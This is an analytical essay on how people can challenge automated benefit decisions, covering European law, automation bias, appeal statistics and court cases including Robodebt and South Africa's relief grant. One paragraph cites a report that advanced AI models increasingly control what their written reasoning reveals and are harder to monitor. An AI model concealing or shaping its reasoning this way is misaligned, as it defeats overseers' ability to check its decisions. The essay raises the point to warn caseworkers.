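In March 2025 the US State Department announced that an AI tool would review foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. They gave the students no evidence and did not explain how they were using the tool, so a student whose post the software had misread would not have known which post to explain.

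Third, the rent applicant needs her data, including the bank entry and the label the software gave it. Under European privacy law, an agency has a month to answer a request for personal data and can take two more if the request is complex. Dutch law gives people six weeks to object to a decision, so the deadline could pass before the data arrives. The agency should either enclose the data with the refusal or start the six weeks when it supplies it.

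Human review should then be simple, provided that the reviewer can consider facts the software leaves out. If the system has no category for one-off payments, an official who can only re-enter the figures will get the same refusal. The reviewer should be someone other than the official who accepted the recommendation, and needs authority to change the result.

If the reviewer upholds the refusal, she needs to be able to appeal to a tribunal outside the agency. The tribunal must be able to decide for itself whether the €3,000 was wages. Checking only whether the agency followed its procedures would not help her, because the agency may have followed all of them. The tribunal also needs the agency's internal instructions, which Dutch judges apparently did not get in the childcare cases.

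If she wins her appeal, the agency must pay what it owes from the original date, correct the label and tell any other office that received the wrong figure. If it pays her but leaves the label in place, the software may reject her claim again next year.

### What European law gives the applicant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22 covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI. Europe's data protection authorities read it as a ban, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

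The ban has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. Government agencies will normally rely on a law. This weakens the applicant's position, because the GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's views and a right to contest the decision only when it rests on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature chooses them, and it would do well to include those three guarantees.

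The agency could also argue that an official made this decision. The authorities' guidelines require the official's involvement to be meaningful, so the applicant would have to show what the official did. She has a good argument if the agency's logs record 200 approvals that day and no changes, but without logs she will struggle to prove what the official did.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice helps her. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should cover a risk score that one public body produces and another almost always follows. It is less certain how far the reasoning applies when an agency's staff use a score the agency produced itself.

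In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A woman in Austria could not get a phone contract because an algorithm judged her a poor credit risk, and the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets when she asked why. The court held that the company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this requirement by just handing over a formula, but it might by showing how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

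#### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because it applies even when an official makes the decision. The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for assessing eligibility for benefits. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but not to a review or a new decision. Software that only applies rules written by people probably falls outside the Act, so the Act might not help the woman who sold her car.

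BEUC proposes that people first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to the market surveillance authority. It also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should apply to Article 86. That is plausible, since both laws are meant to let people use their other rights, but the court interpreted only the GDPR in that ruling.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the 2026 Omnibus did not move the Act's general start date. But the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027. An agency can therefore reply that Article 86 is in force but that no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could answer that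 Annex III already lists benefits systems, but the agency has the better argument. For systems already in use by December 2027 and left unchanged, the wait could last until August 2030.

#### Attempts to loosen the rules

The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, in a separate bill on data protection. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* explains that the bill would have allowed automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of banning them with some exceptions. It would also have let organisations treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could make the same decision. The second change would hardly have affected benefits, which rest on statute rather than contract, but the first would have made automated decisions the norm.

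By March 2026, a draft of the member states' first compromise no longer included the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the whole bill on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the Parliament and Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 remains the law until they agree on a text.

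Britain has already replaced its default ban on significant decisions made by software alone with conditional permission. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may make such decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest. Data protection law itself gives British benefits applicants these rights, whether or not a benefits statute does.

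Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026. Anyone advising an applicant there should check the new text, since many published summaries still describe the old one.

### Whether officials catch the software's mistakes

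All these laws assume that an official who looks at an automated result can tell when it is wrong. To test that assumption, Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, sorted them by their central principle and compared each principle with research on how people use such tools.

| What the policy does | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by software | 20 | Most high-stakes systems already involve an official, and a token review avoids the rule |
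| Insists that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Officials often follow wrong advice and override good advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and what the policies suggest is hard to achieve or does not improve decisions |

People tend to defer to automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems that the software did not flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In one study of live face recognition in London, police officers judged the software's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores were low enough for release. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

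Some evidence, however, suggests that human reviewers can catch automated errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault had given child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about each family and could see that some scores did not fit.

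Green also doubts that review after a complaint will produce better decisions. This part of the argument is weaker, because most of the research concerns people who second-guess a prediction with little new information. The woman who sold her car can give the reviewer a contract, and a complaint like hers is much easier to judge than whether a defendant will reoffend. The more serious problem, which Green also raises, is that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and a slow review leaves people without the money while they wait.

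#### Newer experiments

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

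Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern the same year when they asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, and they followed the most biased recommendations in up to 90 percent of cases.

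Both experiments used simulated decisions, and neither concerned benefits. But there is good reason to expect the same result in a welfare office, where officials see one file at a time and so would miss a discriminatory pattern that an audit could find.

#### Who gets the blame

Green also charges that human oversight protects agencies and vendors from criticism. The company that developed the COMPAS risk score acknowledged that the score could be wrong and advised staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County predicted "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its child welfare tool because workers would use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to depart from them.

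When a score is wrong, everyone who chose, sold or approved the software can blame the official who failed to override it. That official probably had no say in buying the software and may not know how it works. Green's evidence consists of statements made in defence of the tools, so it is better evidence that blame can be shifted than of how often this happens, and nobody has counted the cases. An agency can reduce the risk by making a named senior manager responsible for the system's error rate, however many officials sign off its results.

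### Making review more effective

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the software's recommendation matters. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Adding an explanation alone worked less well. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so an agency should not choose one by asking staff which they prefer. A benefits reviewer could read the claim and the applicant's evidence first, write down a provisional decision and only then open the software's recommendation.

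Agencies often require written reasons only from officials who disagree with the software, which makes agreement the easier choice. Officials should give a short reason for every decision, whether or not they agree with the software. Workload also limits review, since an official with 40 files in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each, barely enough to read a bank statement. A reviewer whose office has a target for savings or recovered money has an incentive to let refusals stand.

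An agency can measure whether review works by putting test files with known errors into the normal queue. If reviewers correct 20 out of 50, they catch about 40 percent of such errors. Without a test like this, a low rate of changed decisions could mean that the software is good or that nobody is really checking its decisions.

### What different explanations let a person do

Agencies and vendors can explain the same refusal in several ways, and each is useful for something different.

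| Explanation | What the applicant might learn | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General account of the system | The software estimates income from bank entries | Argue that bank entries are a poor measure of income |
| Data and reasons in her case | It recorded the €3,000 as wages | Send the sale contract and get the decision changed |
| What would have changed the result | With an income below €1,800 she would have qualified | Plan her next application |
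| Justification of the whole system | Who accepted this error rate, and why | Press for a different policy, together with others |

Computer scientists call the explanation in the third row a counterfactual. Software can produce it without revealing the model, and people understand it easily. Supporters also argue that it gives people back some control, since it tells them how to get the result they want.

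Pamuk objects that this control has drawbacks. The person learns what to change but not why, and usually sees only one or a few of the possible changes, which someone else selected. In Pamuk's example, a child protection system tells parents what they must do to keep their child. It might advise them to keep appointments, but also to get mental health treatment or move house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if they could not see the connection. The explanation also implies that the parents are the problem, when the system may be at fault.

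This objection is strongest when the advice concerns how someone lives. The rent applicant has a more basic problem, because a counterfactual about her income assumes that the agency recorded it correctly. It would be more useful to tell her, "You would have qualified if we had not counted the €3,000 as wages," because that identifies a choice by the agency that she can dispute. An agency that offers counterfactuals should therefore include some about how it classified the data, and should always list the data itself.

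Pamuk is also sceptical of full technical transparency, because few citizens can read a model's parameters and the experts who can are not accountable to the public. Pamuk prefers a plain-language justification of the whole system, measured against standards set through politics. This would help people organise against a bad policy, but it would not get this woman her rent money. For that, she first needs what the second row of the table describes.

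#### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any refusal, including a wrong one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The report is about monitoring AI systems, not benefit letters, but if specialists cannot be sure that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, a caseworker should not assume that it does.

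It is safer to require stated reasons that are enough to justify a refusal by themselves. An official should be able to check each stated fact against the file and each rule against the law, and should sign the refusal letter only if together they justify the decision. If they don't, the refusal has no valid basis, whatever made the model recommend it. Where a model influenced the result, the agency can also rerun the case with one fact changed. If the stated reason is income but the model's recommendation stays the same when income is lowered, income was probably not the real reason.

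### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal, the tribunal gets 50 justified appeals. If 80 percent of those succeed, it corrects 40 errors:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40, or 4 percent of the wrong refusals

This leaves 960 people without money they were entitled to, although officials could accurately report that four out of five people who appeal win. Even if the tribunal decided every appeal correctly, it would fix only 50 errors, because almost no one with a good case appeals.

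The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, also depends on how many people appeal without a good case. The table assumes that the tribunal rejects all of their appeals.

| Situation | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Errors corrected | Overturn rate | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal | 50 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 4% |
| Some unjustified appeals as well | 50 | 90 | 40 | 29% | 4% |
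| Appealing becomes much easier | 300 | 900 | 240 | 20% | 24% |

The overturn rate falls from 80 percent in the first row to 20 percent in the last, while the tribunal corrects six times as many errors. A reviewer who judged the system by its overturn rate would conclude that the first version was the better check on wrong refusals.

Real figures from American health insurance resemble the first row. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide publicly funded cover, mostly for older people, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans refused 3.2 million such requests, in full or in part, in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. That works out to about 306,000 reversals, or just under 10 percent of all refusals.

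Nobody knows how many of the other 2.8 million or so refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we cannot assume that four out of five were. But even one in five would be about 565,000, far more than were reversed on appeal. A reversal does not always mean that the plan made a mistake, since a doctor may have sent a missing document later. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

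People with plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace appeal even less often. KFF found that they appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. Appeals therefore reversed less than half a percent of refusals.

To learn how many errors its appeals miss, an agency has to recheck refusals that nobody contested. If experienced officials recheck a random sample of 400 and find 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10 percent, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. Across 10,000 uncontested refusals, that means roughly 700 to 1,300 errors. The agency should publish this estimate next to the number of successful appeals.

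### Correcting more of the errors

The most direct remedy is to have officials review every refusal without waiting for a complaint. At 30 minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time officials for a year. If the reviewers caught half the errors, 500 people would get their benefit. Even if they were careless and caught only one in ten, they would correct 100 errors, more than twice as many as the appeals in the first example. An agency with less money could start with refusals where the software's figures differ from the applicant's, as in the case of the car.

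Continued payment protects people while they contest a decision to stop their benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state cuts off their payments. New applicants usually have no such protection, but an agency could pay them provisionally in cases of hardship. If it paid €400 a month for six months to all 140 appellants in the table's second row, it would pay €240,000 to the 100 who lost, and it would never recover some of that money. It should collect repayments in instalments that people can afford, or it will repeat some of the harm that the Dutch authority did.

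Advisers can help the largest group in the calculation whose refusals go uncorrected, the 950 wrongly refused people who never appeal. An adviser can recognise a mistake, find the right document and advise against a hopeless appeal. If advice raised the appeal rate among people wrongly refused from 5 to 15 percent, corrections would rise from 40 to 120 at the same success rate. The advisers should not depend on the agency for funding, and the refusal letter should include their phone number.

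### Appeals written with AI

Language models now do part of an adviser's work for free. The rent applicant could photograph her letter, ask a chatbot what it means and have a clear appeal within minutes. This could help people who write poorly, speak another language or cannot face the paperwork, many of whom would otherwise never appeal. Agencies that use software to refuse people quickly have little ground to object to appeals written with a chatbot.

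The tribunals have to read the results, however. According to Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A chatbot can turn a one-line grievance into ten pages, and it sometimes invents cases or rules that staff then have to check. If a tribunal can decide 200 appeals a month but receives 300, it will have a backlog of 1,200 after a year, and a new appellant will wait six months.

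Fees would reduce the load, but they would deter the poorest people first, whether or not they had a good case. Banning AI would be hard to enforce and would remove help that some appellants need. A short form with a strict length limit works better. On it, the person can state which fact or rule they dispute, what the right answer is and which document supports it. The woman who sold her car could complete it in three lines, with or without a chatbot.

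Agencies can also prevent many appeals by putting the data and reasons in the first letter and correcting simple paperwork mistakes before a case reaches the tribunal. They should set a short deadline for that stage and pass unresolved cases to the tribunal automatically, because having to ask again at each step gives some people a reason to give up. Tribunals may also want to sort incoming appeals with software, which can reasonably group cases about the same rule or find missing attachments, but a person should read any appeal before the tribunal rejects it.

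## Challenging a whole system through courts, ombudsmen and organised groups

A successful appeal usually corrects only one decision. The software that made the mistake keeps running, and a lower tribunal's ruling is often not binding in later cases. The agency can also keep some cases from reaching a higher court by conceding to the claimants with the strongest arguments. Those claimants then have little reason to continue, and no judge decides whether the system itself is lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years partly for this reason.

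### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt's software compared the earnings recipients had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with yearly totals from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not prove their fortnightly earnings, the software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

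Suppose a woman has no job for the first half of the year and receives A$500 a fortnight. She then finds work, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, which comes to A$26,000 by the end of the year. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the software calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight:

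500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

It therefore claims that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people with a steady income, but people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have one. The scheme also put the burden of proof on recipients, who might have to find years-old payslips to disprove a debt the agency had no real evidence for.

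The Department of Social Services warned repeatedly in January and February 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful*. The proposal to cabinet did not disclose that the agency would use averaging to decide what people were entitled to.

### The tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People who contested their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but a later inquiry found that it had not considered the relevant law. The tribunal ruled against the department on averaging in about 79 percent of these 545 cases.

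The department protected the scheme by not appealing. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, whereas an appeal would have produced a public ruling that other claimants could cite. In a 2017 decision, tribunal member and law professor Terry Carney explained why an average could not establish a debt, but other recipients could not read it. There was roughly one ruling against the department for every 900 people who paid money they did not owe, so it could lose each case and continue the scheme.

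### The test case and the class actions

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the first test case in February 2019 for Madeleine Masterton. Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. The lawyers then filed a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government dropped this debt too, but the case could continue because Amato still had a claim to a small amount of interest. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring her debt invalid, because the average did not show that she owed anything. It had stopped relying on averages alone about a week earlier.

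Robodebt's victims sought money through a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. The court heard that the government had wrongly recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response*. The government had promised refunds in May 2020, before any trial. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million to cover interest for some of the group and legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the government also promised not to pursue the group's invalid debts. Almost a third of the group received no payment, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

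The judge, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced at that stage that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. But in July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found that welfare fraud was minuscule, and that none of the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator or the office that coordinates government legal work had hindered the scheme.

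The class action's lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026, nearly 11 years after the scheme began, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, dealt with setting aside the 2021 agreement and approved a new one. The new settlement is worth A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

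Group members had to register by 6 March 2026 to be paid. A registration deadline tends to exclude people who have moved house or no longer open letters about Robodebt, though some people who repaid a false debt may not have been eligible anyway. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reports that about 125,000 people will receive compensation and that the government planned a law to exempt the money from tax and income tests. The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

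### What Australia has reformed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language notice on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body empowered to monitor and audit such systems. To address the failures described above, it recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on benefits, that departments tell their senior officials about significant rulings, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

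The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. That count apparently leaves out the final, unnumbered recommendation, which would repeal the section of the freedom-of-information law that exempts cabinet documents. That change would have made a misleading cabinet proposal easier to discover.

Parliament replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that advises on how government decisions are reviewed. The following month, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions software makes or helps them make. These disclosures are useful to lawyers looking for a system to challenge, but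 a person with a wrong debt is unlikely to read them.

None of these measures fully closes the gap that kept Robodebt going. Senior officials could read 431 adverse rulings and still do nothing. A stricter rule would require an agency that loses, say, ten similar cases to either appeal one of them within 60 days or apply the ruling to everyone affected.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. Regulations issued in April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software checked applicants against government databases and queried their banks about how much money they had received that month. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check overrode the database check. Applicants rejected by the software could appeal but could not submit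 new evidence.

The bank check counted every deposit as income, so someone who received R700 to buy medicine for a neighbour would exceed the R624 limit and lose the grant. The databases were often out of date and could list people as students or employees long after they had stopped studying or left the job.

Two organisations sued in July 2023: the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement that organises working-class communities around social security. They acted in the public interest as well as on their own behalf. The Institute for Economic Justice says that lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute represented them and that 79 grant applicants gave sworn statements. In January 2025 Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled largely in their favour. The judge:

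- defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments
- struck down the rules that authorised the bank and database checks
- allowed people to apply at the agency's offices and to submit new evidence on appeal
- ordered a plan within four months to fix late payments, since 10 to 15 percent of approved applicants were not getting their money each month

Twala also held that the grant and the income limit were unconstitutionally low. The judge told the government to plan increases but did not set new amounts. The applicants lost on one point, because the judge found nothing wrong with the form asking people how they supported themselves.

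Between March and April 2022, when the new rules began, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. According to the judgment, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at 69 percent. The government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital application process, but the lower income limit may also have contributed. The automated checks probably mattered more later, since only 59 percent of applications succeeded in March 2023, by which time the limit had risen to R624.

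The government obtained permission to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The applicants told the court that the databases were wrong 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The people deciding appeals could consider only the information that had produced the refusal, so they would have reached the same result whether or not the refusal was right. The high failure rate therefore does not show that almost everyone who appealed had a weak case.

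Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, about four times the cost of paying the present recipients. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people the government considers eligible would cost about R81 billion, so the estimate must also include a larger grant or a higher income limit. Correcting the software's mistakes would therefore cost much less than R139 billion.

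The court had not given judgment by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends the order, so the organisations' victory has so far changed little for applicants. The case has also delayed a permanent replacement for the grant, because the Treasury insisted that the social development department wait for the ruling before seeking further approval.

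### Cases in the Netherlands, the United States and France

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to flag people for fraud investigations, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil liberties groups and a trade union sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check whether it was reliable or discriminatory, and they counted this against the state. The government did not appeal, but parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and some private ones, which critics called "Super SyRI".

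Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of those affected. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, but the court ordered it to disclose the method, and experts found that the state had built it on badly flawed data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. A settlement required Idaho to develop and test a better budgeting method.

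In Arkansas, software replaced nurses in deciding how many hours of home care disabled people received. Legal Aid of Arkansas won a lawsuit over the change in 2018 because the state agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and given some people the wrong number of hours. The court barred the agency from using the system, then blocked an emergency rule meant to restore it. The agency adopted a different assessment tool in 2019.

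The French family benefits fund has scored households since about 2010 to choose which ones to investigate. A low income or unemployment raises the score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring, arguing that it discriminates and breaks European data protection law. One of them, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, had already obtained and published the code of older versions. The fund continued to score households after the organisations sued.

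| Case | Legal ground | From launch to lawsuit | From lawsuit to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No evidence of a debt | 3 years 7 months | 9 months |
| South African grant | Rights to social security and equality | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 6 months, now under appeal |
| SyRI | Right to private life | About 3½ years | About 2 years |
| Idaho | Due process | Under a year | About 4 years |
| Arkansas | Poor notice of a new rule | About 1 year | 1 year 4 months |
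| French benefits score | Data protection and discrimination | About 14 years | Filed in October 2024 |

The South African figures run from the April 2022 regulations, and the Robodebt figures run from the start of the scheme to the first test case and then to the Amato orders.

The legal ground for a ruling affects what an agency can do next. The Arkansas ruling concerned procedure, so the agency was free to adopt a similar system once it had given proper notice. A ruling that the method itself is unlawful, as in Robodebt, is harder to get around. Even then, a legislature can often authorise a replacement, as the Dutch parliament did.

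### What organised challengers need

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that public consultation is not enough, because whoever runs it chooses the agenda and participants. People who were left out, or who disagree with the result, need ways to challenge it collectively. The prospect of a challenge also gives decision-makers a reason to listen earlier. The paper sets three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, power must be divided between institutions that can check one another, and challengers must have some information from sources other than the body they are challenging. The paper is mainly about AI companies, but it cites Robodebt as a case where many kinds of pressure worked together, including complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, lawsuits and official inquiries.

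The first condition fits these cases well, because an organisation with lawyers brought or supported every one of them. This evidence is one-sided, since systems that nobody had the means to challenge do not appear in a list of court cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, by comparison, parents sued one at a time and kept losing in the highest court for years.

Robodebt shows that formally dividing power is not enough. The tribunal was separate from the department and ruled against it hundreds of times, but its rulings had no effect beyond each case. Cohen and Suzor add that people who act as checks must be protected from arbitrary dismissal and conflicts of interest. The government did not renew Carney's appointment after the 2017 rulings. Whatever the reason, tribunal members who depend on the government for another term have less freedom to rule against it.

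Information mattered in every case, but it did not have to be technical. The French groups had code and the Idaho experts had the formula, while the South African organisations relied on applicants' sworn accounts and on studies of the databases. By the hearing, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. Robodebt's challengers could work out the averaging method from their own debt letters, but they lacked the internal legal advice. This delayed the class action's larger settlement by five years, because the evidence that led to it came out only through the Royal Commission.

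In every successful challenge, the system had also broken a law, a factor that the three conditions leave out. Cohen and Suzor recognise that courts can intervene only where the law sets limits. Even a well-organised and well-informed group will lose in court if the statute clearly permits what the agency is doing and no constitution or treaty overrides it. The group then has to persuade the legislature instead.

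### Choosing a tool

| Tool | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class action | Money for many people whose claims are too small to pursue alone | It usually comes after the harm, and fees reduce the payout |
| Lawsuit by an association | A challenge to the rule itself, which the agency cannot end by paying one person | Some countries require a plaintiff who has suffered harm |
| Ombudsman investigation | Free to use, with access to internal files | An ombudsman usually cannot order a change |
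| Legal aid test case | Lawyers who see the same mistake in many clients' files | The agency can settle, and the government often controls the funding |
| Complaint to a regulator on behalf of a group | Cheaper than a lawsuit, and a regulator may be able to inspect the system | The regulator may be slow or choose not to act |

Standing, the right to bring a case, deserves particular attention from lawmakers. Centrelink could end Masterton's case by cancelling one debt, but it could not have ended an association's challenge to the averaging method that way. An association's settlement can also help everyone affected. When Black Sash, a South African civil society group, sued over the relief grant in June 2022, the government agreed to raise the income limit from R350 to R624 for all applicants. To address the common worry that open standing lets any organisation with a grievance tie up an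 agency in court, lawmakers can limit standing to groups that have worked on the subject for several years, and courts can dismiss weak claims early.

European data protection law lets non-profit groups complain to regulators on behalf of people who ask them to. It also lets member states allow groups to complain without being asked. This option matters for risk scores because people who do not know that software has scored them cannot ask anyone to represent them.

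An ombudsman can notice a pattern across hundreds of complaints, but depends heavily on honest answers from the agency. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and criticised its letters and its service to recipients, but did not declare the scheme unlawful, and the government cited the report to defend it. An incomplete investigation can therefore be worse than none. The Royal Commission proposed a duty for agencies to assist the Ombudsman, which would help. It also recommended that the Ombudsman, who cannot make binding decisions, be able to refer matters to the new tribunal, which can.

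Legal aid is probably the best value of the five. Victoria Legal Aid's two test cases helped end a scheme that has cost more than A$2.4 billion, and legal aid lawyers also brought the Arkansas challenge. Governments have a motive to cut funding for lawyers who sue them, so legal aid, like an oversight body, needs a multi-year budget from the legislature. The Royal Commission asked the Australian government only to "have regard" to this work when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

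### Whether courts are too slow and know too little

The cases partly support the complaint that courts are slow. The five rulings in the table came about two and a half to five and a half years after the systems launched, while false debts or lost care hours accumulated. But in Australia and the Netherlands, most of that time passed before anyone sued. Earlier disclosure and better-funded lawyers would shorten that part without changing the courts. Judges can also act before the final ruling, as they did in Idaho and Arkansas, where they temporarily blocked cuts for people who had sued. Delays from appeals are harder to fix, as the South African applicants have found.

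Judges' lack of technical knowledge has mattered less than critics might expect. In Robodebt the error was simple arithmetic, and in Arkansas the court only had to decide whether the agency had given proper notice. The Idaho court relied on expert witnesses. The SyRI judges could not inspect the model, and sensibly counted this against the government. Courts may find it harder to judge whether a score discriminates, because the answer depends on which error rates they compare and on having enough data. For such claims, a court should appoint its own expert and require the agency to run the expert's tests.

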